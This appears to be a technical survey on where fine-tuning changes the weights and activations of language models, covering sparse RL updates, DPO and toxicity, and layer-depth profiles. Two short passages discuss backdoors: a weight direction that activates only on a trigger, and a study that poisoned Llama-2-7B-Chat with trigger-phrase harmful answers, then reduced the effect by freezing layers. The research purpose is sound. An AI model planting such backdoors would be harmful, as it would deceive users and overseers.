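The same Frobenius norm can also belong to very different changes within a single matrix. If a change has rank one, its only singular value equals its Frobenius norm. Random noise spreads its energy over all the directions. For an $n$ by $n$ matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation $s$, the Frobenius norm is about $sn$ and the largest singular value about $2s\sqrt{n}$, so

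$$\frac{\sigma_1(\text{rank one})}{\sigma_1(\text{noise})} \approx \frac{sn}{2s\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}.$$

With $n = 4{,}096$ the ratio is 32, so for an input along the right direction, the rank-one change can have 32 times the largest effect that noise of the same norm can have on any input. It has no effect on an input perpendicular to that direction.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these extremes. In Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction held an average of 4.2% of each matrix's update energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, so its singular value was roughly two and a half times as large. Low-rank training can come much closer to the limit. In the chess model that reasons in vectors, the largest singular value of the layer 19 down-projection change was 94% of the change's Frobenius norm.

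### Choosing which weights to train

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, tested whether it matters which weights change. They attached LoRA matrices to Qwen and Llama models, froze $A$ at random values, and trained only 10,000 to 50,000 entries of $B$, which starts at zero. The smaller models' adapters have about 20 million parameters. In one condition, they picked the entries at random. In the other, they ran a few dozen examples through the untrained adapter and picked the entries with the largest average gradient. This favours entries whose gradients have the same sign across examples.

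They then trained the models on mathematics problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model and test | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
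| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 70.4 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

For the Qwen base models, random entries gave almost no improvement, while the same number of chosen entries matched full LoRA or came close. But on MATH-500, the instruction-tuned Llama model gained nearly as much from random entries. Random entries also did well under supervised fine-tuning, where Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.6% on seven general tests, against 62.4% with full LoRA.

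Sehanobish and Lovering explain the contrast with the arithmetic of the 32-layer example, applied to training steps instead of layers. In supervised fine-tuning, gradients at different steps had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, so their effects accumulated. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was between -0.03 and 0.04, so most of the movement cancelled out and only entries with a consistent gradient changed much.

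They also compared how far the trained entries moved with how much the predictions changed. On 100 MATH problems, they checked how many of the base model's 25 most likely next tokens were still in the fine-tuned model's top 25. Training random entries produced update norms similar to those from training chosen entries, but it hardly changed the predictions.

The chosen entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones, so "similar" is a little loose, but this difference can't explain the result. If effect were proportional to norm, half the movement would produce about half the change in predictions, and the random entries produced almost none. Using the norm of $B$ instead of $BA$ also makes little difference, because multiplying by a fixed random $A$ with many more columns than rows scales all changes by about the same factor.

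Between 70% and 98% of the chosen entries were in the first five layers, yet the predictions that Sehanobish and Lovering read off at each layer differed most from the base model's in the late layers. The effect of training grew with depth, so a layer-by-layer profile of the weight changes would be highest near the input, while a profile of the changes in predictions would be highest near the output.

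### Preference training and toxic text

In the best-known case of barely changed weights having a strong effect, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*). The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

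The weights before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.99 everywhere, and the average norm difference was below 0.00001 for everything except the output matrix. The norm difference is more convincing evidence that the change was small. The cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own, since two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length.

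To explain the effect, Lee and colleagues treated each MLP block as a set of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a value vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that response. They found value vectors that raise the scores of insults and swear words. DPO had left these vectors almost unchanged, but their neurons responded less because the stream arriving at them had shifted. The shift was the sum of tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers.

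Those value vectors had mostly moved in the direction opposite to the shift. But most of the neurons had slightly negative responses on the test prompts, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses it. Predicting even the sign of the effect therefore requires knowing both the weight change and the input.

Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by multiplying the key vectors of seven neurons by ten, which raised the score to 0.458. This shows that the model could still produce toxic text, but not where DPO made its change, because the edit doesn't undo any of that change.

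Lee and others corrected part of this account in a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then ran the original models with the responses of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity set to their average values after DPO. If DPO works by reducing these neurons' responses, this should lower toxicity by about as much as DPO does. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

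The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the residual stream away from the direction associated with toxicity and the others moved it towards it, so the fall in toxicity was the difference between two large opposing sums.

Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. But the groups by definition include every neuron that helped, which amounts to more than half of all MLP neurons. The result therefore supports a distributed explanation and doesn't narrow down where the change is located. It also concerns activations, and neither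 study restored any weights to their base values.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

A change can also be spread evenly over the layers while most individual weights stay where they were. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a category in which they include DPO and similar methods. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, against 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its weights. (Like *TopoTuner*, they used a fixed threshold, in this case 0.00001.)

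The changed weights were spread across the layers and made up a similar fraction of nearly every matrix. Only the normalisation gains hardly changed. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report ranks, the average rank of the changes was over 99% of the maximum. A sparse matrix can easily have full rank, as the identity matrix does with only one non-zero entry in each row.

Full rank doesn't mean all these directions matter, because rank counts even very weak directions. For example, Altaf found that only 3% of the directions in the change from OLMo 2 1B's reinforcement learning stage were stronger than rounding alone could have produced.

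Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, to test whether the other weights needed to be trainable. The new models did slightly better than the originals, scoring 72.2% rather than 69.8% on MATH500 in one case and 41.9% rather than 40.3% on a set of reasoning tests in the other. Training can therefore succeed with the other weights frozen. The trainable weights were spread over every layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about which layers matter.

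Researchers disagree about why so many weights stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that most of them really receive no update, mainly because the model trains on text that it already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for diverging from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. This result counts against Lee and colleagues' suggestion that such a penalty keeps changes small and distributed, although it concerns how many weights change, not the size of the changes.

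Other researchers attribute the sparsity to number precision. *RL's Razor* reports that repeating its training in 32-bit numbers instead of BF16 gave identical performance but removed the sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the resulting updates are too small to change the BF16 value. At the learning rate in those experiments, a step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its BF16 value is sure to change, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. In a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* found that more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed between one synchronisation and the next, but fewer than 1% of their BF16 copies did.

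Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the changes look sparse, but argue that it amplifies this pattern rather than causing it. They point out that the training software accumulates updates in 32 bits, and that separate runs still change many of the same weights. In their account, reinforcement learning makes small updates, and the structure of the pre-trained weights directs those updates away from the "principal" weights, which are the largest entries when a matrix is rebuilt from only its strongest singular directions.

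They support this with three findings. The visible changes overlapped less with principal weights, and more with small weights, than chance would predict. Learning was slowest when they trained only the principal weights, while training about 70% of the weights, selected to favour small and non-principal ones, matched full training. When they rotated or reordered the weights of two layers without changing what the model computes, the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others.

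These experiments give good evidence that the base model determines where visible changes appear, but they are weaker at separating steering from rounding. Rounding hides more of the change in large weights, and principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would also make training seem to avoid them. Rotating a layer changes which of its weights are small, so rounding would also cause the visible changes to move. Comparing the 32-bit weights of several runs would be a better test.

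The dispute matters less to someone examining a released model, because updates that never reached the stored weights can't affect its behaviour. The stored change affects only a small share of the weights, about the same share in every layer, and it accounts for everything these models gained in fine-tuning.

### What a flat, small profile leaves open

A model's behaviour can change strongly even when the weights in every layer change only slightly. The preference-trained GPT-2 is one example, and Altaf's measurements of OLMo 2 suggest that small weight changes are routine in current post-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed OLMo 2's weights by 9.8% of their size, while the later preference and reinforcement learning stages each changed them by less than half a percent.

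A flat profile also does not show that all layers contribute equally. Take 32 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, one per layer, each with a change of norm 1. In 31 of them the change is random noise, and in the remaining one it is concentrated in a single direction. An input of length 1 along that direction shifts the output of that matrix by 1 and the output of each of the others by about 1/64. If the 31 noisy shifts combine at random, their total is about 0.09. One layer then shifts the output more than ten times as much as all the others together, even though the profile is flat. Such a direction could carry a backdoor, since it would have no effect until a trigger added a component along it to the input.

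An analyst could find the odd matrix in this example by looking at its singular values, though working out what a direction does in an unknown model is harder. But the size and concentration of a weight difference may not show, even together, whether a model learned what its training data was supposed to teach. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half, which leaves nothing consistent to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is chance. The two weight differences were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum.

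## Why the last layers usually change most

Many layer profiles rise towards the output. In Kshirsagar's chess models, the last ten layers changed 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the first ten. In the BF16 version of Nemotron-3.5, Sandha and colleagues found more than half of the stored change in the last third of the model. There are exceptions, such as Gemma-2-2B, whose middle layers changed most. The rise may occur because training puts new behaviour near the output, or it may come from the way training works, in which case it would look much the same whatever the model learned.

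### The rise in OLMo 2

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues examine the pattern in Mistral-7B and in four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the developers had released versions that had supervised fine-tuning but no later preference or reinforcement learning stage.

The activations of the base and fine-tuned versions stay similar through most of the network and diverge near the end. Zhao and colleagues compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models arrange a set of inputs in the same way. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA was above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. Fine-tuning moved the average activation vector by less than 1 unit in most layers, but by more than 12 at the end.

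For the weight profile, they themselves fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured the Frobenius norm of the change in each layer's four attention matrices combined. In OLMo 2 13B, this norm was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. The profile omits the MLP matrices, which hold most of a layer's weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changed MLP weights more than attention weights in three Llama models, so the omitted changes may well be larger than the measured ones.

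Zhao and colleagues then swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. Replacing the first fifth of the layers in the base OLMo 2 13B with their fine-tuned versions lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.001. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They conclude that alignment is "architecturally localized rather than distributed". In their account, new information joins existing knowledge in the middle layers, while the large changes in the last layers overwrite older features and cause forgetting.

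The effects of the swaps are too small to support this. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so if the experiment used all of them, the three effects amount to roughly 14, 28 and 42 questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are marginal and suggest that the two models differ too little internally for a swap to show more. But a test that barely detects the difference between the models can't show which layers are responsible for it. The swaps have a similar pattern on other datasets and models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but an effect of 0.003 on a knowledge test is still weak evidence of where a model learned to follow instructions. A better choice would be a test on which the fine-tuned model clearly beats the base, such as IFEval, an instruction-following test that Zhao and colleagues used for other measurements but not for the swaps.

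Their training experiment produced larger effects. They divided each model into five equal segments and trained LoRA matrices in only some of them, with the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant. These are the GSM8K accuracies they give, with segments counted from the input:

| Model | All layers | Best segments | First or last segment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.19 | – | 0.135 (last) |
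| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (second) | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (second to fourth) | 0.22 (first) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (second and third) | 0.25 (first) |

Dividing the model into smaller parts gave a similar result on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. When training was limited to one tenth of OLMo 2 13B at a time, accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first tenth to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last.

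The last layers are therefore a poor place to train on their own, even though they change most when all the layers are trained. This doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning puts a skill, because when a LoRA update is confined to one segment, any solution has to be in that segment. The best segments also differ between models, and Zhao and colleagues identified them by comparing test scores, which favours segments that scored well by chance. Oddly, the 32B model's best score is lower than the 7B model's, so the scores probably depend a good deal on the training or test set-up.

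Two other studies find that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) compared many fine-tuned models and found that the gain in accuracy correlated best with the size of the weight change at about 60% of the depth. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They estimated how much each connection between components contributes to the task, using a first-order approximation of what happens when corrupted input reaches that connection.

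The important components clustered in certain layers, but these were largely unrelated to the layers whose attention patterns and activations had changed most. Li and colleagues checked the estimates by corrupting the chosen connections, which hurt performance much more than corrupting the same number of random ones. However, a component that matters for a task in the fine-tuned model may have mattered just as much in the base, so the result doesn't show which changes produced the improvement.

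### Distance from the loss

The usual explanation for the rise is that the last layers are closest to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens on its way back through the network. The mathematics of the residual stream doesn't require this. If $L$ is the loss, $h_N$ the stream after the last layer and $J_k$ the Jacobian of what layer $k$ adds to the stream, then the gradient at layer $\ell$ is

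$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_N}\,(I + J_N)(I + J_{N-1})\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1}).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the unchanged output gradient plus terms that pass through one or more of the later layers. Those terms can strengthen the gradient or partly cancel it, so whether it weakens on the way back to earlier layers depends on the model.

Even where the signal does weaken, the most common training algorithm largely compensates. Adam, which most developers use in some variant, keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's recent gradients and another, $v_t$, of their squares. At step $t$ it changes the weight by

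$$-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all of a layer's gradients become a hundred times smaller, $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ both shrink by a factor of 100 and the step stays the same. Only when the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator does the step shrink too. Under Adam, then, smaller gradients in the early layers don't by themselves produce a rising profile.

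The last layers can change most because developers sometimes give earlier layers lower learning rates, to protect the general features those layers learned in pre-training. Suppose each layer's rate is 95% of the rate of the layer above it. The first layer then trains at 57% of the top rate in a 12-layer model and 31% in a 24-layer model. Adam's steps are proportional to the learning rate, so if the layers were otherwise alike, the last layer would change 1.8 times as much as the first in the 12-layer model and 3.3 times as much in the 24-layer model. Someone who has only the two sets of weights can't tell whether the developer set the rates this way.

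### Consistent and inconsistent gradients

Because Adam evens out the size of individual steps, a weight's total movement depends mainly on how consistently its gradient points one way. Take 1,000 steps of one unit each. If they all have the same direction, the weight ends 1,000 units from where it started. If each direction is random, the typical distance is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. (Adam's running average spreads the effect of each gradient over several steps but hardly changes the total.)

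Late layers can change much more than early ones even if their gradients are only slightly more consistent from step to step. Suppose the gradients in the early layers are pure noise, while those in the late layers have equally large noise plus an average one tenth as large. Let one unit be the typical random movement of a weight in one step. Over 1,000 steps, random movement typically takes an early weight about 32 units from its starting value. The average gradient moves a late weight about 100 units, and including random movement brings its typical total to about 105, or 3.3 times the early weight's change. After 10,000 steps the ratio is about 10, because consistent movement grows in proportion to the number of steps and random movement only with its square root. The ratio can therefore rise with the length of training even if nothing else changes.

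Gradients might agree more near the output because the last layers receive fairly direct pressure to make certain words more likely. If most of the training answers open with the same phrase or use the same layout, this pressure will be similar from batch to batch. Gradients for early layers may vary more, because they pass back through all the later layers, whose response depends on the prompt. The rise would then partly measure how repetitive the training answers are.

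It is plausible that late layers move further because their gradients point in similar directions from step to step, but the direct evidence compares training methods rather than layers. Sehanobish and Lovering measured how much of the gradient survives when many steps are added together, on a scale where 1 means no cancellation. For three Qwen models, supervised fine-tuning scored between 0.81 and 0.93 and reinforcement learning between 0.18 and 0.28. Testing the explanation would require the same measurement for each layer. A developer could get it by recording the size of every step in each layer and dividing the layer's net change by the sum of those sizes, but an outside auditor could not, because they see only the net change.

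### Billa's equal-step control

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) is the broadest test of why changes concentrate near the output. It covers 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including two models that aren't transformers. Billa compared activations rather than weights, running 290 short texts through each model before and after training and recording the activations at seven depths. At each depth, Billa rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance, which ranges from 0 (identical apart from rotation) to about 1.41 (unrelated). The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances shows whether the change increases with depth.

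The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs without the special control described below. These runs cover 38 combinations of model and training objective, each trained in five ways. Two of the five favour a rising profile by design. One used lower learning rates for earlier layers, by the same 5% per layer as in the example above, and the other froze the bottom half of the layers. Without these two, the slope is still positive in 113 of 114 runs, so they aren't the main cause.

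A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. When Billa trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, to produce sentence vectors, the distance was 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 in the middle and 0.57 at the end. The fitted line rises because the first point is so low.

To test whether larger updates in the later layers cause the slope, Billa ran an equal-step control. After each Adam step, it rescales every layer's update to a norm of exactly 0.001 times that of the layer's weights, keeping the update's direction. If unequal step sizes cause the slope, the slope should disappear.

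The results depend on the objective and on how the model's blocks fit together. In sequential blocks, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its part. In parallel blocks, both read the same input. The objectives fall into two groups. The first resembles pre-training, with the model predicting missing words, missing spans of text or the next word. The second consists of SimCSE and Barlow Twins, two "contrastive" methods that train a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same text and to keep the vectors from all becoming alike. Each cell gives the slope under standard training and then under the equal-step control:

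| Model | Blocks | Pre-training objective | Missing spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
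| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

The slope stayed clearly positive in 10 of 12 cases for models with sequential blocks, and in 2 of 8 for those with parallel blocks. With SimCSE, the slope disappeared in all four models that generate text. Billa attributes this to contrastive objectives giving the early layers of such models almost no gradient. The control then enlarges the resulting tiny, noisy updates to full size. In OPT-125M, the change near the input went from 0.009 to 1.19, so the control had scrambled layers that ordinary training barely changes.

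The difference between block types didn't hold up in larger models. Billa repeated the control for next-word prediction on one larger model from each family:

| Model | Blocks | Standard | Equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

At the smaller size, only the sequential model keeps its slope under the control. At the larger size, both models do, and the parallel model's slope is steeper. With two sizes per family and one run at each, it isn't clear whether this is a trend. Billa concludes that the rise has several causes, and that their mix varies with the model, its size and the objective.

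### What the control equalises

The equal-step control fixes the length of each step but not how far the weights end up from their starting point. The runs for next-word prediction took 15,625 steps. If a layer's steps pointed in random directions, its weights would end up about $0.001 \times \sqrt{15{,}625} = 0.125$ times their own size from the base. If the steps all pointed the same way, the weights would move many times their own size. A late layer with more consistent gradients can therefore have a much larger net change even under the control. Where the slope remains, unequal step sizes can't be its only cause, but unequal net weight changes could be.

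The control also makes the overall change larger in some models. Billa chose the value 0.001 to produce about as much total change in activations as standard training. But in Pythia-160M, next-word training under the control changed the activations at 40% of the depth by 0.96, compared with 0.09 under standard training. The change was 0.37 near the input and 0.48 at the end, so the activations changed much more in the middle than at either end, even though the slope was zero.

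Billa's BERT runs offer some evidence on whether consistent gradients concentrate change near the output. One objective was to judge whether two sentences are consecutive. The model initially called 88% of pairs consecutive when only half were, so most examples pushed it in the same direction. The average gradient was 0.62 times as large as its variation between examples, compared with 0.08 for predicting missing words. The slopes were 1.09 and 0.26 respectively, which fits the idea. Barlow Twins doesn't fit, because its slope was 0.57 even though its gradients had almost no consistency. The gradients were also measured in the last layer before training started, so they don't show whether early layers had less consistent ones.

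### Even weight changes, rising activations

A simpler reason why activations differ most near the output is that each layer's activations reflect the weight changes in all earlier layers as well as its own. The difference in activations can therefore grow from layer to layer even when the weight changes are spread evenly.

If the 32 layers in the earlier example each shift the residual stream by 0.03, shifts in the same direction add up to 0.12 after layer 4 and 0.96 after layer 32. Shifts in random directions add up to 0.06 and 0.17. In both cases the activation profile rises even though the weight profile is flat. Billa's distance is relative to the overall size of the activations, so the stream's growth with depth can offset some of this accumulation, and later layers can also shrink a difference. Accumulation is still enough to explain a positive slope in many cases, including under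 the equal-step control.

The same caution applies to a correlation that Zhao and colleagues report in OLMo 2 13B. Across layers, the size of the weight change had a correlation of −0.79 with the similarity of the activations, and they interpret the weight changes as the cause of the shift in activations. But activations tend to drift apart with depth for almost any distribution of weight changes. If the weight changes also happen to grow with depth, the two will correlate even if the last layers' own changes contribute little to the shift.

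The share of the change at the very end also depends on the architecture. Measured by CKA, the last of Billa's seven depths accounts for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 medium and nearly 100% in OPT-125M, but only 47% in Pythia-160M. The two highest figures may partly reflect how CKA works, since a few very large activation values can dominate it and hide changes in the others.

Billa also tried using the activation profile to decide where to train. For BERT-base, LoRA matrices in the most-changed layers did worse than matrices in randomly chosen layers on two of three objectives. For Mamba-130M, a non-transformer model whose change is concentrated in the last layers, matrices in the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. Spreading the same number of parameters over all the layers usually beat both.

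None of these runs involved instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and all the training text came from Wikipedia. They are good evidence that a rise in activation change is normal and can appear when a model simply continues its pre-training objective on more text. We can't infer from them what a chat model's weight profile should look like.

### Overwriting

A large change in the deep layers could also mean that fine-tuning destroyed something the model had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* argues this for a transformer with 109 million parameters that had learned to predict planetary orbits. Before fine-tuning, a linear readout from its activations tracked gravitational force with a correlation of 0.91 on test orbits unlike those in its training data. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole model on a small dataset to output the force directly.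 On the same tests, its answers had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

The weights changed by less than 2% of their size in blocks 0 to 4 and by about 10% in blocks 5 to 10. CKA between the two versions stayed close to 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones. The researchers then examined the 20% of MLP neurons whose weights had changed most. Among these neurons, the best correlations with the planet's speed and with its distance from the star each fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass held steady. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning overwrote the model's knowledge of physics with shortcuts that worked on the narrow new data.

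This result gives better grounds than the OLMo 2 results for treating a concentration of change in the late layers as the behaviour's location. The early blocks' activations had barely changed, so the deep blocks received nearly the same inputs as before. The collapse in similarity must therefore come mostly from the deep blocks' own weight changes, not from changes accumulated through earlier layers.

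It is less certain whether those changes erased the physics, because a quantity that no single neuron tracks well may still be readable from many neurons together. It is also puzzling that mass survived. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so losing that quantity should have affected the model's performance on the data least. Restoring the base weights one deep block at a time, and checking when the readout of force recovers, would show which changes disrupted it.

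The paper also cites earlier work on a cause that applies when developers attach a new output layer with random initial weights. Early in training, such a layer sends back noisy gradients that can distort features the model has already learned. This should matter less for language models because they usually keep their pre-trained output matrix. Billa avoided the problem by using only pre-trained output layers or none.

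Zhao and colleagues apply the idea of overwriting to OLMo 2, but their evidence for it is thin. They measured perplexity on the text of IFEval to see how well OLMo 2 13B kept its earlier abilities (lower is better). Perplexity was 14.70 after training LoRA matrices in all layers, 14.65 after training only the last fifth, and 14.54 after training middle layers. The largest difference is about 1%, and training only the last fifth did slightly less harm than training everything. If forgetting happened mainly in the last layers, we would expect training only those layers to be one of the most harmful choices.

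### Layers that matter whatever the data

If the starting model determines which layers fine-tuning affects most, we should be able to identify those layers before seeing the training data. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tested this on five chat models, fine-tuning each on five datasets. They then restored five neighbouring layers at a time to their values before fine-tuning and recorded how much the loss on test data rose. They describe the layers whose restoration raised the loss most as those that fine-tuning modifies most. But the experiment measures how much the model depends on the change in those layers, not how far the weights moved.

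The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with an average rank correlation between 0.61 and 0.87 depending on the model (1 would mean identical rankings). Liu and colleagues also predicted the ranking from the untouched chat model, using CKA to measure how similar each layer's activations were to those of its neighbours. Restoring a layer tended to do most harm where activations changed abruptly from one layer to the next. The correlation between similarity to neighbours and loss was negative for every model and dataset, ranging from −0.51 to −0.97.

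In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the critical layers were in the middle of the network, not at the end. The activations changed most abruptly between layers 8 and 14, and the loss was highest when Liu and colleagues restored layers in the middle. If this model's weights had changed most in the late layers, comparing weights would have drawn attention to the wrong layers. The restoration comparison is slightly biased against the ends of the network, because the two layers at each end are never at the centre of a group.

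The critical layers also affected how easily a model could acquire a backdoor. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests, half of which contained a trigger phrase and came with harmful answers. GPT-4 judged the attack successful on 35% of test requests. Freezing the five layers with the least abrupt changes during training reduced this to 17.7%. Freezing the five critical layers reduced it to 9%, so the model still learned some of the behaviour without changing them.

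Some evidence suggests that the size of the weight change may also be independent of the data. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* reports a correlation of nearly 1 between the profile of weight changes from further pre-training on Tibetan text and the profile from the supervised fine-tuning that followed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because large matrices have large norms at both stages, which raises the correlation, and because the second change includes the first if the researchers measured it from the original base.

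Results like these weaken the case for using a profile to infer what a model has learned. If question answering, mathematics and general instructions all depend on much the same layers, a change in those layers doesn't show which of them the model has learned. A profile is more informative when it differs from those of other fine-tuned versions of the same model.

When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B, which has had no chat training, their prediction method gave correlations between −0.31 and 0.15, too weak to predict much. An analyst comparing a chat model with its pre-trained base is also studying a first round of fine-tuning, so the base model's activations may not predict which layers will matter.

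## Undoing or keeping one component's share of the change

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's attention and MLP matrices together. Reversion (undoing one component's change) and transplant (adding only that change to the base model) both measure how much of the new ability depends on either. If $m$ is a test score and $S$ the part under test, then

$$\text{reversion cost} = \frac{m(\text{tuned}) - m(\text{tuned, } S \text{ reverted})}{m(\text{tuned}) - m(\text{base})}, \qquad \text{recovered share} = \frac{m(\text{base} + \Delta W_S) - m(\text{base})}{m(\text{tuned}) - m(\text{base})}.$$

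If training changed only two components, A and B, then reverting A in the fine-tuned model produces the same model as transplanting B into the base model. The share of the behaviour lost by reverting A is therefore 1 minus the share recovered by transplanting B. A small loss means that B produces most of the behaviour without A, but it doesn't show how much A would produce without B.

### Two parts, either of which is enough

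Suppose the base model scores the right answer to a question 2 points below the best wrong answer. The attention change raises the right answer's score by 3 points, and so does the MLP change.

| Weights | Lead of the right answer | Model correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2 | No |
| Base with the attention change | +1 | Yes |
| Base with the MLP change | +1 | Yes |
| Fully tuned | +4 | Yes |

Either change alone recovers the whole gain, and reverting just one loses none of it, as with the two interchangeable groups of layers in the rhyming model. Someone who transplanted only the MLP change would conclude that the ability is in the MLPs.

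If the base model starts 5 points behind instead, the leads are −5, −2, −2 and +1. Now neither change is enough on its own, so both are necessary, although the changes are the same as before. A component can therefore be unnecessary for a test's easy questions but necessary for its hard ones.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the two cases to an OR gate and an AND gate. They discuss copying activations between prompts, but the same logic applies to weights. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects the OR case to an old problem in philosophy. If a cause is defined as something without which the effect would not have happened, then when two simultaneous events are each enough to produce the effect, neither counts as a cause.

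An interaction term $I$ measures how far two parts depart from simple addition:

$$r_A + r_B + I = 1,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the recovered shares. $I$ is −1 in the first case above and +1 in the second. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, provide a real example from a model that reads images and text, which they had fine-tuned on facts about particular people. Transplanting the MLP weights restored 79% of what both components restored together, and transplanting the attention weights restored 58%. The interaction is therefore −0.37. Ko and colleagues conclude that the MLPs store most of the identity information, but they didn't compare them with random parts of the same size, and MLPs hold about two thirds of the layer weights in this model.

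When parts overlap like this, reverting both does more than the two separate reversions would suggest. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case in Apertus, an open language model that had become worse at a discrimination task after fine-tuning. Restoring the base attention blocks in the first eight layers improved the discrimination score by 0.17, restoring the MLP blocks improved it by 0.18, and restoring both improved it by 0.59. (The first figure is uncertain, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.40.)

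### Later layers that compensate

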